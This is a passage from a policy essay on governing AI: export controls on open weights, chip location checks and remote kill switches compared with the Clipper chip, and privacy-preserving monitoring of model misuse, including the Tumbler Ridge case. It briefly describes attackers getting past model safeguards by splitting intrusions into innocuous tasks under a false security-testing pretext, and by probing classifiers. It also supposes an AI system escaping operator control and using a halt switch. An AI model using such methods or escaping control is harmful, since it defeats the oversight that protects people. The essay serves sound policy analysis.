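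CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, published later that month, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. The turn isn't certain, because simpler licences could let most releases go ahead after some paperwork, and the commerce ministry calls the revision routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. If the ministry used the licences to refuse strong hacking models, it would in effect ban the most important developers from publishing them, and it would only have to deal with a handful of companies.

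Lopez Conte (2026), in a paper for the United Nations' disarmament institute, UNIDIR, titled *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warns that open-source AI is spreading among malicious non-state groups and that policy has not kept up. This is a reason to act before a model is published, because those groups are the least likely to give it up afterwards.

### How long the difference might last

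It is too late to effectively ban models as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without inspecting private computers, because GLM-5.3's weights have been public since August. Stopping companies from hosting it would inconvenience honest users and some criminals who wouldn't bother to run it themselves. Enforcing a ban beyond that would require searching private computers for copies.

Governments can still prevent the next generation of open-weight models from being published, but not for long. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, one that matches OpenAI's Astra models could appear in the first half of 2027. To prevent that, a publishing ban would have to be in force in China by then, and an American law would not be enough.

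If the two governments agreed, they could probably enforce limits on training through data centres and chip factories until at least the end of the decade. Epoch AI's forecast for decentralised training supports that, and Plan A's estimate for consumer hardware suggests a few years more. Enforcement after that is harder to predict. Alexander writes that an agreement without trust becomes impossible once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, and that preventing this altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". He wants the agreement to have served its purpose before that becomes pressing, which he takes to mean within a few decades. The timing depends on how fast training methods improve, which nobody has predicted well, and on the level of ability a model needs to count as dangerous. For hacking, that level may be well below the one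 Plan A was designed to control.

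## Are controls built into AI chips like the Clipper chip?

To limit AI training, a government has to know who has the chips and what they are using them for. Some proposals would build these checks into the chips themselves, and the most ambitious would let a government shut the chips down remotely. In 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, compared such ideas to the Clipper chip, the US government's 1990s attempt to promote encryption that the police could undo. The comparison doesn't fit a check on a chip's location, which can work without revealing what the chip is computing. It fits a remote off switch better, because anyone who stole the keys to one could shut down a large share of the world's AI computing at once.

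### How Clipper worked

In April 1993, the White House announced Clipper, a chip the NSA had designed mainly for telephones that scramble calls. Its cipher, Skipjack, used keys of 80 bits, 24 more than DES, so trying every key would take about 17 million times as long (2^24 ≈ 16.8 million). The government kept the cipher secret and put it only in chips that were hard to take apart, so that nobody could build a version that lacked police access.

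Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Officials split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless without the other. NIST kept one part and an office of the Treasury kept the other. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new key for that call, and each chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". The field held the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum, and the call's key encrypted with the chip's own key. The chip encrypted the whole field with another key, which all Clipper chips shared.

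Police with a court order would record the call and decrypt the field with the common key to read the chip's serial number. They would then ask both agencies for their parts of the chip's key, combine them, and use the whole key to recover the key for the call. The chip's key would also let them decrypt any other call from the same chip, including old recordings, so people had to trust them to destroy the chip's key when the court order ran out.

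The government let only five outside cryptographers study Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, and they found no weakness. The key was split between two agencies, but both answered to the president, so the split gave people less protection from a dishonest administration than from a dishonest clerk. Criminals could use other encryption, and foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80 percent of people opposed the chip after hearing what it did. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge an access field that the other telephone would accept but the police could not use. This was feasible because the field was protected by a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values.

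AT&T's Clipper telephone cost more than $1,000. The FBI bought about 9,000 to try to start a market, but few other customers followed. By 1996 the government had moved on to making export licences conditional on promises of key recovery. After it published the Skipjack cipher in 1998, cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but they did not break the full cipher. Nobody is known to have stolen the keys from the two agencies that held them, but the keys covered so few telephones that there was little reason to steal them. Clipper is therefore good evidence about what customers will refuse to buy, but it did not really test whether a government can guard such keys.

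### Why engineers distrust built-in access

Fifteen cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, made the fullest case against exceptional access in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted phones and messages.

One objection is that access makes a system more complicated. Every added part can contain flaws or interact badly with the rest, and engineers have trouble testing a feature that is supposed to work in secret. Access also conflicts with a good practice in modern messaging apps, which delete the key to each message after use so that someone who breaks in later can't read old messages. An app that lets the police read old messages has to keep some way of recovering those keys.

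The engineers also objected that whoever holds keys for millions of people becomes a far more attractive target than any one of those people. They pointed to the US government's personnel office, which had disclosed a few weeks earlier that hackers had stolen its files on millions of employees.

The remaining objection is that if a company can open messages for an American court, China or Russia will demand the same, and no technical feature can distinguish a good government from a bad one.

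Two break-ins at telephone companies test these objections fairly well. From 2004 until March 2005, somebody tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vodafone's exchanges, made by Ericsson, came with software for lawful wiretaps, but Vodafone had not bought the program that would have shown its staff which taps were active. The intruders installed their own code, which switched on the wiretap function and copied the calls to prepaid phones. Vodafone and Ericsson noticed the intrusion only because a change to that code made some text messages fail. Greek judges later issued a warrant for a former American embassy employee, but no court has convicted anyone.

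This supports the point about complexity, because a feature that the company didn't use and couldn't properly monitor provided much of what the intruders needed. People skilled enough to alter a telephone exchange might have managed without it, but with more effort and a greater risk of discovery.

In late 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies. A 1994 law requires these companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, and the hackers copied some information police had requested under court orders. A foreign spy service can use such information to learn which of its agents the police are watching. The US cybersecurity agency then advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps.

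Salt Typhoon shows that wiretap systems attract spies and that a foreign government can exploit access meant for the American police. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without such systems. The hackers also took call records and listened to some conversations, and they got in partly through old flaws in network equipment that would have existed without any wiretap law. Most countries have had wiretap systems in their telephone networks for decades, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how often intruders have used them.

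### The case for controlling chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the early case for using chips to govern AI. Officials can count chips, whereas data, methods and trained models are easy to copy. The nineteen authors, from OpenAI and various universities and research institutes, disagreed about which controls would be desirable, and they proposed limits on all of them:

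- leave out consumer hardware and small-scale computing;
- develop methods that protect privacy, and use them;
- control chips only for risks that a government has to prevent in advance;
- review regularly which chips the rules cover;
- give the people affected legal safeguards.

From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critical reply, agrees that it is much easier to restrict hardware than software without overriding people's rights. But it predicts that states that demand a register of something will go on to demand control of it.

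The proposals differ greatly in how much a thief or a hostile official could do with them.

| Control | What leaves the machine | Who holds the keys | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The key to each call, encrypted | Two agencies, half each | Decrypt calls, including old recordings |
| Customer checks | Nothing | There are none; sellers keep records | Learn who buys chips |
| Location verification | A signed reply and the time it took | Each chip keeps its own | Learn roughly where chips are |
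| Reports of large training runs | Nothing; the developer reports the size of the run | None, unless chips also sign records | Learn a developer's plans |
| Remote halting | Perhaps only the chip's identity and status | Whoever can send the order to stop | Stop the chips |

In a **customer check**, the seller finds out who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US chip rules of January 2026 also require chipmakers to show that buyers check their own customers, to certify that the chips will be physically secure, and to have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. None of this needs a connection to a chip in use. But the records could leak and show competitors who is building what.

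Paperwork also fails when people lie on it. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says large-scale chip smuggling undermines American export controls. Such smuggling is the main argument for checking where the chips are after the sale.

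The simplest way to verify a chip's location is to send an inspector. A server can also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in a nearby data centre. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the chip had been smuggled to Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

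The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby. Heavy traffic can make a nearby chip appear distant, in which case the server has to try again. The exchange shows which chip answered and how long it took, but reveals nothing about the chip's work. The server checks the chip's signature with a public key, so nobody outside the chip needs a copy of the secret key. The agencies that held Clipper's keys needed copies because their job was to decrypt. The chip itself is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracted the secret key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

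Under one kind of control, developers or cloud companies tell the government how much computing a large training run used. European Union law already requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Plan A would make such reports public. These reports contain no user messages and require no encryption keys. Sastry and colleagues warn that they could still expose trade secrets, or private information if a cloud company reported too much about its customers.

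**Remote halting.** Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that works only while it has a valid digital licence, which a regulator periodically renews. If the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down. A variant would allow a large training run to start only after several parties approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Plan A's halt, which either the United States or China could order, also relies on software in the chips. The planners accept that the software might not be ready in time, and would use cruder switches until it is.

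Sastry and colleagues also describe a control that needs no outside key if the manufacturer sets it permanently at the factory. The chip exchanges data at full speed with a set group of other chips and only slowly with the rest, so nobody can join thousands of them into a machine for training a leading model. The chip sends no reports, and there is no shutdown command for a hacker to steal. But the control might also slow down harmless work that needs many chips.

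### Checking a training run without reading it

A government needs a way to check the reports it receives on training runs, but no company or rival government would want to show inspectors its model and training data. Yo Shavit proposed a way around this in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short number that changes if the weights change but can't be used to reconstruct them. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The developer would repeat short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trusted, and the inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched.

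Researchers have also developed "zero-knowledge" proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its data. Sastry and colleagues suggested them as a research topic. Later in 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given answer. Proving how a model was trained was much slower. Another system from that year needed about 15 minutes for a single training step on an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, and training a leading model takes many thousands of steps on a network at least 10,000 times as large. These proofs protect secrets very well, but they were far too slow for the training runs that governments worry about.

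Hardware can do a similar job more cheaply. Since 2023 Nvidia has sold chips that can produce a signed statement identifying themselves and the protected software they are running. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of the server processors these chips work with. They extracted the processors' signing keys and could then make work appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it was not.

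The attack requires someone to attach a device to the server, which should reassure customers who fear remote hackers. But the data centre's owner can attach anything, so inspectors would need to back up signed statements of this kind with seals, cameras or surprise visits, at least until chips are harder to tamper with.

Location checks are closer to everyday use. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The tool uses signal delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia's original description also listed power use, temperature and how busy each chip was, which aren't needed to locate a chip. A competitor could use such data to work out when a company was training a model.

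A hundred thousand is a small number for a company that sells millions of these chips a year. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that customers had mostly chosen to use the tool, so its record so far is evidence that the method works for owners with no reason to hide where their chips are. A smuggler would not install it. The only clue would then be the missing report, which is useful only if honest owners are required to report.

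### Nvidia's position and China's suspicions

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to fit advanced chips with location verification. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking but published no evidence of a backdoor.

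Nvidia replied a few days later in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, who wrote that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them. He cited Clipper as a warning. He argued that a hidden way to disable a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could find. He rejected comparisons with features for locating or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

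Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch but has little bearing on location checks, which can work without accepting outside commands. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to location checks, arguing that the Chip Security Act would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power. Any code that answers messages from a network can contain a flaw, so some added risk is likely, though how much depends on the design. Signing a random number is a small task that Nvidia's newer chips already perform for other purposes, whereas a tool that can install updates or change settings would let an intruder do far more.

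China's suspicion is also a practical problem for Washington because it gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. A buyer abroad can't easily tell whether a location check is part of a system for disabling the chip remotely, and has little reason to trust an American company's word that it isn't. When the bill and two others advanced in July 2026, Beijing objected again, this time saying that such curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

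### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The Senate version of the bill gave exporters 180 days to add location verification and required them to tell the Commerce Department if somebody moved or tampered with a chip, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It also provided for stronger "secondary" protections later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

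The committee's text is more flexible, giving the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or simply a periodic inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the department could respond by inspecting at random. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment to the House's annual defence bill that would begin with a study of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them.

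*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by July the Chip Security Act was also heading for the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking was feasible. His account, reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is based on conversations, not documents. Nvidia did not comment.

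On 30 November Nvidia moved closer to what the bill asks for, announcing that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. It would also continue to check at customers' sites that chips had not moved. This doesn't contradict Reber's post on kill switches, but these customers can no longer choose whether to use the tool. The next day, House investigators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than 11 hours. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

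The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills for the first time that day (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law, but the final text was not yet out on 5 December. The mechanisms in the committee's version are for finding diverted chips, and requiring a built-in remote off switch would be a much bigger step.

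### Who could steal the off switch?

A stolen halting key would not let anyone read a message, which is the most important difference from Clipper. People would also notice the theft as soon as the thief used the key, because the chips would stop, whereas someone with stolen Clipper keys could have listened undetected for years. But a thief who stopped the chips could interrupt every service that runs on them, including those that hospitals, banks and network defenders use. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, might use such a switch, and conclude that only extremely serious risks could justify one.

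Clipper split each key between two agencies, so a thief had to steal both halves. Under Plan A either government can stop the chips, so a thief needs only one government's key. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each holder has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its key or half-key, independently of the other. Over ten years, a thief has about a 0.9 percent chance of getting both halves of a Clipper key (0.096 × 0.096) and about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one of Plan A's two keys (1 − 0.99^20).

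Plan A can't fix this by requiring both governments to approve an order, because a government breaking the agreement would refuse to stop its own chips. Each government could divide its key among several offices and require most of them to approve an order. That would help protect against theft of the key, but not against flaws in the switch. The intruders at Vodafone found the wiretap function in the exchange and turned it on without stealing a key from the Greek police.

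Even companies that routinely guard signing keys can lose them. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole two certificates for signing Windows software. Although both had expired, criminals used them to make malware look genuine. The certificates could not be used to disable chips, but the keys to a worldwide off switch would be far more valuable to a thief.

A manual switch may be safer than a remote one. If somebody has to visit the data centre to cut the power, halting the chips takes longer, but a hacker abroad can't do it. The United States has little need for a remote switch on chips in its own territory, where it can send inspectors or, as with Fable 5, a letter. A remote switch would be most useful for chips in other countries, but their governments would have to accept that the United States or China could turn off their data centres.

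## Can misuse of AI be detected if people use it privately?

A government can count and locate AI chips without reading anything people type into a model. But a company has to examine conversations, or have software do it, to detect a customer using its model to break into networks. When people run a model on their own machines, nobody else sees the conversations. For hosted models, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun building systems in which software checks the conversations but the company's staff can't read them. These systems are for business customers who accept the checks, so they don't help detect misuse by someone who avoids the checks by using an open-weight model.

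### What the providers look at

End-to-end encryption can hide a message from the company that carries it, because the company only has to deliver it. An AI company has to answer the message, so its computers normally need the text in readable form. Providers use this access to check each exchange for misuse with classifiers, and they keep logs that they can search for patterns later. OpenAI, for example, keeps prompts, answers and classifier results from its developer service for up to 30 days by default.

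Businesses with sensitive data can apply for "zero data retention", under which the provider discards the text after answering. A classifier can still check each request, but some attacks look harmless when requests are checked one at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A hacker can also divide a break-in into small, ordinary-looking tasks. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group doing this against about 30 organisations. The group, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state, had told the model that the tasks were security tests.

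Since June 2026, Anthropic has required users of its Mythos-class models to let it keep logs of their conversations for 30 days, including most businesses whose conversations it previously didn't retain. Its staff can't read the logs by default. A few approved reviewers can open conversations that software has flagged, and a record they can't alter shows each time they do. Anthropic deletes the logs after 30 days unless the software has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

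Both companies also check who their users are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. They show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Penetration-testing firms can apply for the middle level, which lets up to 75 approved users develop exploits. These firms must provide evidence such as a testing accreditation or credit for finding a published flaw. The highest level is for testing systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

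OpenAI asks individuals applying to its Daybreak programme for a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough to get access. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer the programme in every region, so teenage researchers like those who worried about export licences in 2015 would also have trouble joining.

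These checks create records that criminals can steal. In 2025, hackers obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord, which had collected many of the photos to check users' ages.

### Three ways to keep a conversation private

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many people can use it at no extra cost. The strongest open-weight models need a machine costing $10,000 or more and still trail the best hosted models by months. When people run a model on their own computers, no provider monitors its use, so investigators have to search the victim's network for traces of an attack after it has begun.

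**Sealed hardware.** Some processors encrypt their memory so that even the data centre's staff can't see what a program is doing. The user's device checks the processor's signed record of which program is running, and sends data only if it trusts that program. Since 2024, Apple has run some of its AI features this way on its own chips, and it publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. WhatsApp and Google introduced similar services in 2025. OpenPCC is a free program and standard for building such services, and it also hides who the user is, according to an announcement on the Cloud Security Alliance site.

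Marcin Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2025 that Nvidia's sealed mode, which provides this kind of privacy, slowed language models on an H100 by only 4 to 8 percent. The main limit is that users have to trust the chip, and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can extract a server processor's signing keys. Criminals can also rent sealed machines and run an open-weight model on them without the cloud company seeing what they ask it.

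**Computing on encrypted data.** With homomorphic encryption, a server can do calculations on data that it can't read. A toy cipher, for example, encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Then 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. A server that multiplies 8 by 27 gets 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. That is the encryption of 6, so the server has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number. This cipher is useless for real secrets and can only multiply. Practical schemes can also add, and those two operations are enough to approximate nearly everything else a neural network needs.

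Systems that run language models on encrypted data are still extremely slow. THOR, a system published in 2025, needed about ten minutes on one data-centre chip to process 128 words or word pieces with BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. The same chip can do that in a few thousandths of a second without encryption. Cachemir, a 2026 paper, reports that its system takes just under 100 seconds to generate each word or word piece with a model that has eight billion parameters. At that speed, an answer of 400 pieces would take about 11 hours.

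Even if running AI on encrypted data became fast, it would not help a provider detect misuse. The provider could run a classifier on the encrypted conversation, but the result would be encrypted too, and only the user would have the key.

Encrypted messaging services can detect some abuse without reading messages, because recipients report it and scammers contact far more strangers than ordinary people do. But a hacker's conversation with an AI model has no recipient who might report it.

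### Scanning on the user's own device

The remaining place to look for misuse is the user's device, before anything is encrypted. Governments and companies have argued for years about this client-side scanning, mostly as a way to detect images of child abuse.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints of images from child-safety organisations. The fingerprint was designed to stay the same if someone resized the photo. Apple's staff would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

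Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and made harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched those of other images. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes. It postponed the plan in September after protests from customers and researchers, and dropped it in December 2022. The next year an Apple executive said that scanning everyone's stored files would give data thieves new ways to break in and could lead to demands to search for other things.

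In October 2021, fourteen security researchers made the general case against such systems in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Several of them had also written *Keys Under Doormats*, the 2015 paper against exceptional access. *Bugs in Our Pockets* argues that users can't tell what a secret list of fingerprints contains, so a government could add political images and the phone would search for those too. Because the scanner is on every phone, attackers can study it and learn to alter forbidden pictures until it misses them, or send someone an innocent-looking picture that sets off an alarm. The scanner also searches everyone, unlike a court-ordered search, which is directed at a suspect.

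Apple planned to scan for known images, which are about the easiest thing to detect. A list of fingerprints couldn't identify requests for help with hacking, because people can phrase them in too many ways. A scanner would have to classify requests by their meaning, which is more error-prone. It would also have to run on people's own computers, and they could remove it unless manufacturers locked the machines.

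The European Commission proposed in May 2022 letting authorities order messaging services to look for child-abuse material, including in encrypted messages. In practice this would have required client-side scanning. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. National governments could not agree until November 2025, when they settled on a version without compulsory scanning. It would make permanent a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules that lets companies scan voluntarily, and the Commission would later review whether compulsion was needed. The governments and Parliament still had to negotiate a final text, but neither side's version would force a service to scan encrypted messages.

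### Rare crimes and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people when the thing it looks for is rare. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a service has 500 million users and one in a million is planning a serious attack. This rate and the ones that follow are invented. The classifier flags 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and report 90 percent of the flagged planners and 1 percent of the flagged harmless people to the police.

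| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 |
| Flagged by software | 450 | About 500,000 |
| Reported to police | 405 | About 5,000 |

The software correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless users, yet it flags about 1,100 of them for every planner. After human review, police still get 12 reports about harmless people for each correct one. For half of the software's alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one harmless user in 1.1 million.

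At ten minutes per case, about 45 full-time reviewers could read the flagged conversations in a year, which a large company can afford. The review is a greater burden on the half a million harmless users, because a stranger reads something they thought was private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions many ordinary reasons for discussing violence with a chatbot, including fiction, history and fear after an attack in the news.

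Unlike people who often ask about mass violence, people who often ask for exploits usually have a job that explains it, and they can prove it. If the provider knows that a flagged customer is an accredited testing company, a reviewer can clear the alarm quickly. That is the best argument for identity checks, although an attacker who takes over such a customer's account would get the same trust.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

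On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five students at the local school, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The killer had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI knew about the account.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company's software had flagged the killer's account in June 2025 and that staff had reviewed the conversations. By O'Leary's account, they banned the user but didn't tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The killer opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

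OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for contacting the police, and no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. The company says it would report the account if it found it today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

The New York Times (2026) counted 37 lawsuits filed by survivors and victims' families by early September. British Columbia sued OpenAI later that month. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that managers refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI has not published the conversations and refused to give them to the province. It is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy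 order* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the decision in June 2025 was reasonable. No one can know whether the police would have prevented the attack eight months later.

OpenAI's monitoring did find the killer's account, and critics mainly object to what the company did next. Although people often cite the case as an argument for more monitoring, it is better evidence for a clear rule on when to call the police, which British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has asked for. If the killer had run a model on a home computer, nobody would have seen the conversations or had anything to report.

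In June, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, on chatbots. It would require companies to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, if any, for reporting chats to the police when they suggest a risk of death or serious injury, but it would not require them to report users. An opinion article, The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, predicts that this will encourage companies to report more, and that police will get private conversations without a judge's approval. The law firm Torys (2026) expects a long wait before the rules apply, because the government must first set up the regulator and consult the public on every regulation. In September, British Columbia's attorney general also asked for a change to the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*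 (2026).

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy opposes making compulsory reporting the main response. It argues that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a huge scale, yet reporting would take effect only when harm was already close. It would focus more on how companies design their chatbots. OpenAI was cautious about reporting because it thought police arriving unannounced could harm a troubled young person. The example with invented numbers suggests that this would happen often if the threshold for reporting were loose.

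### Who else benefits from the logs

Monitoring has caught plenty of less dramatic misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, until OpenAI banned its accounts. Logs also help protect customers. Anthropic says that some attackers use login details stolen from businesses, and that it can hardly detect this without watching for unusual activity.

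But a company that keeps conversations can be made to hand them over. Whittaker cites Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison for helping her daughter end a pregnancy. Police got the evidence from Facebook messages that Meta could read. Whittaker connects the case with the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling on abortion, although the abortion took place before the ruling and broke an older state law. The case still supports the main point, that a company can't choose which laws its logs will help to enforce.

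So far, governments have made few such demands of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for conversation content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The company sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports in the same period, as US law requires for apparent abuse images. Most of what reaches the authorities therefore comes from the company's own checks.

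### Checks that staff can't read

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across many conversations without showing the conversations to its employees. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the text stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Software examines related conversations together. If it finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity, and the customer gets the full alert. A customer who thinks the alert is false can show OpenAI the text.

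Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic soon announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Its software would check logs in the customer's own cloud account and send any warnings to the customer's security team. That could help a bank catch a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. It would do much less about a customer that was itself a front for criminals, so the system depends on Anthropic choosing its customers well.

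OpenAI's system is further along than Anthropic's. OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing among its data controls and requires it for customers who want zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised hacking model. Anthropic said its system would arrive in phases from autumn 2026, and in November still described it as forthcoming. In the meantime, it has let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without logs, although it had called logs necessary for detecting serious attacks. It may have done this because it trusts those businesses, but competition with OpenAI probably mattered too.

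Customers have to trust the provider's software to report only what the provider promises. A classifier running inside sealed hardware could reduce that problem, because outsiders could check which program handles the text and what it can send out. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, makes this case in a 2026 conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, but calls it "an open area of exploration" and lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. There is also a difficulty similar to the one with Apple's scanner. If the provider publishes the classifier, attackers can practise against their own copy until they find requests that it misses, but if the provider keeps it secret, users have to rely on auditors to say what it looks for.

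Identity checks could also reveal less. To issue an anonymous credential, an organisation that accredits penetration testers would check a tester's qualifications and give them a digital signature. The tester could then prove to an AI company that they hold a valid signature without showing their name, and the accrediting organisation would not learn where they used it. The technique is decades old and widely used for simpler tasks. Apple devices can prove to websites that a request comes from a real device without identifying it, and Google has built a system that lets people prove their age from a digital ID without revealing anything else.

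OpenAI and Anthropic instead ask security researchers for their identity documents, partly so they can ban people who misuse their models. A credential can also make bans enforceable if it gives each tester one fixed pseudonym per provider, so that a banned tester can't come back under another. But the accrediting organisation would have to stop people from getting several credentials, and testers might sell or lend theirs. A tester's requests may also reveal who they are, for instance by naming the company they are testing.

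Keeping logs for only a short time is the simplest compromise, and both companies already do it. A thief or a court can get only the logs that still exist, but a court can also order a company to stop deleting them. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI told the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased, including ones users had deleted. The order lasted until late September. It didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

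## Does the law treat AI models as it treated encryption software?

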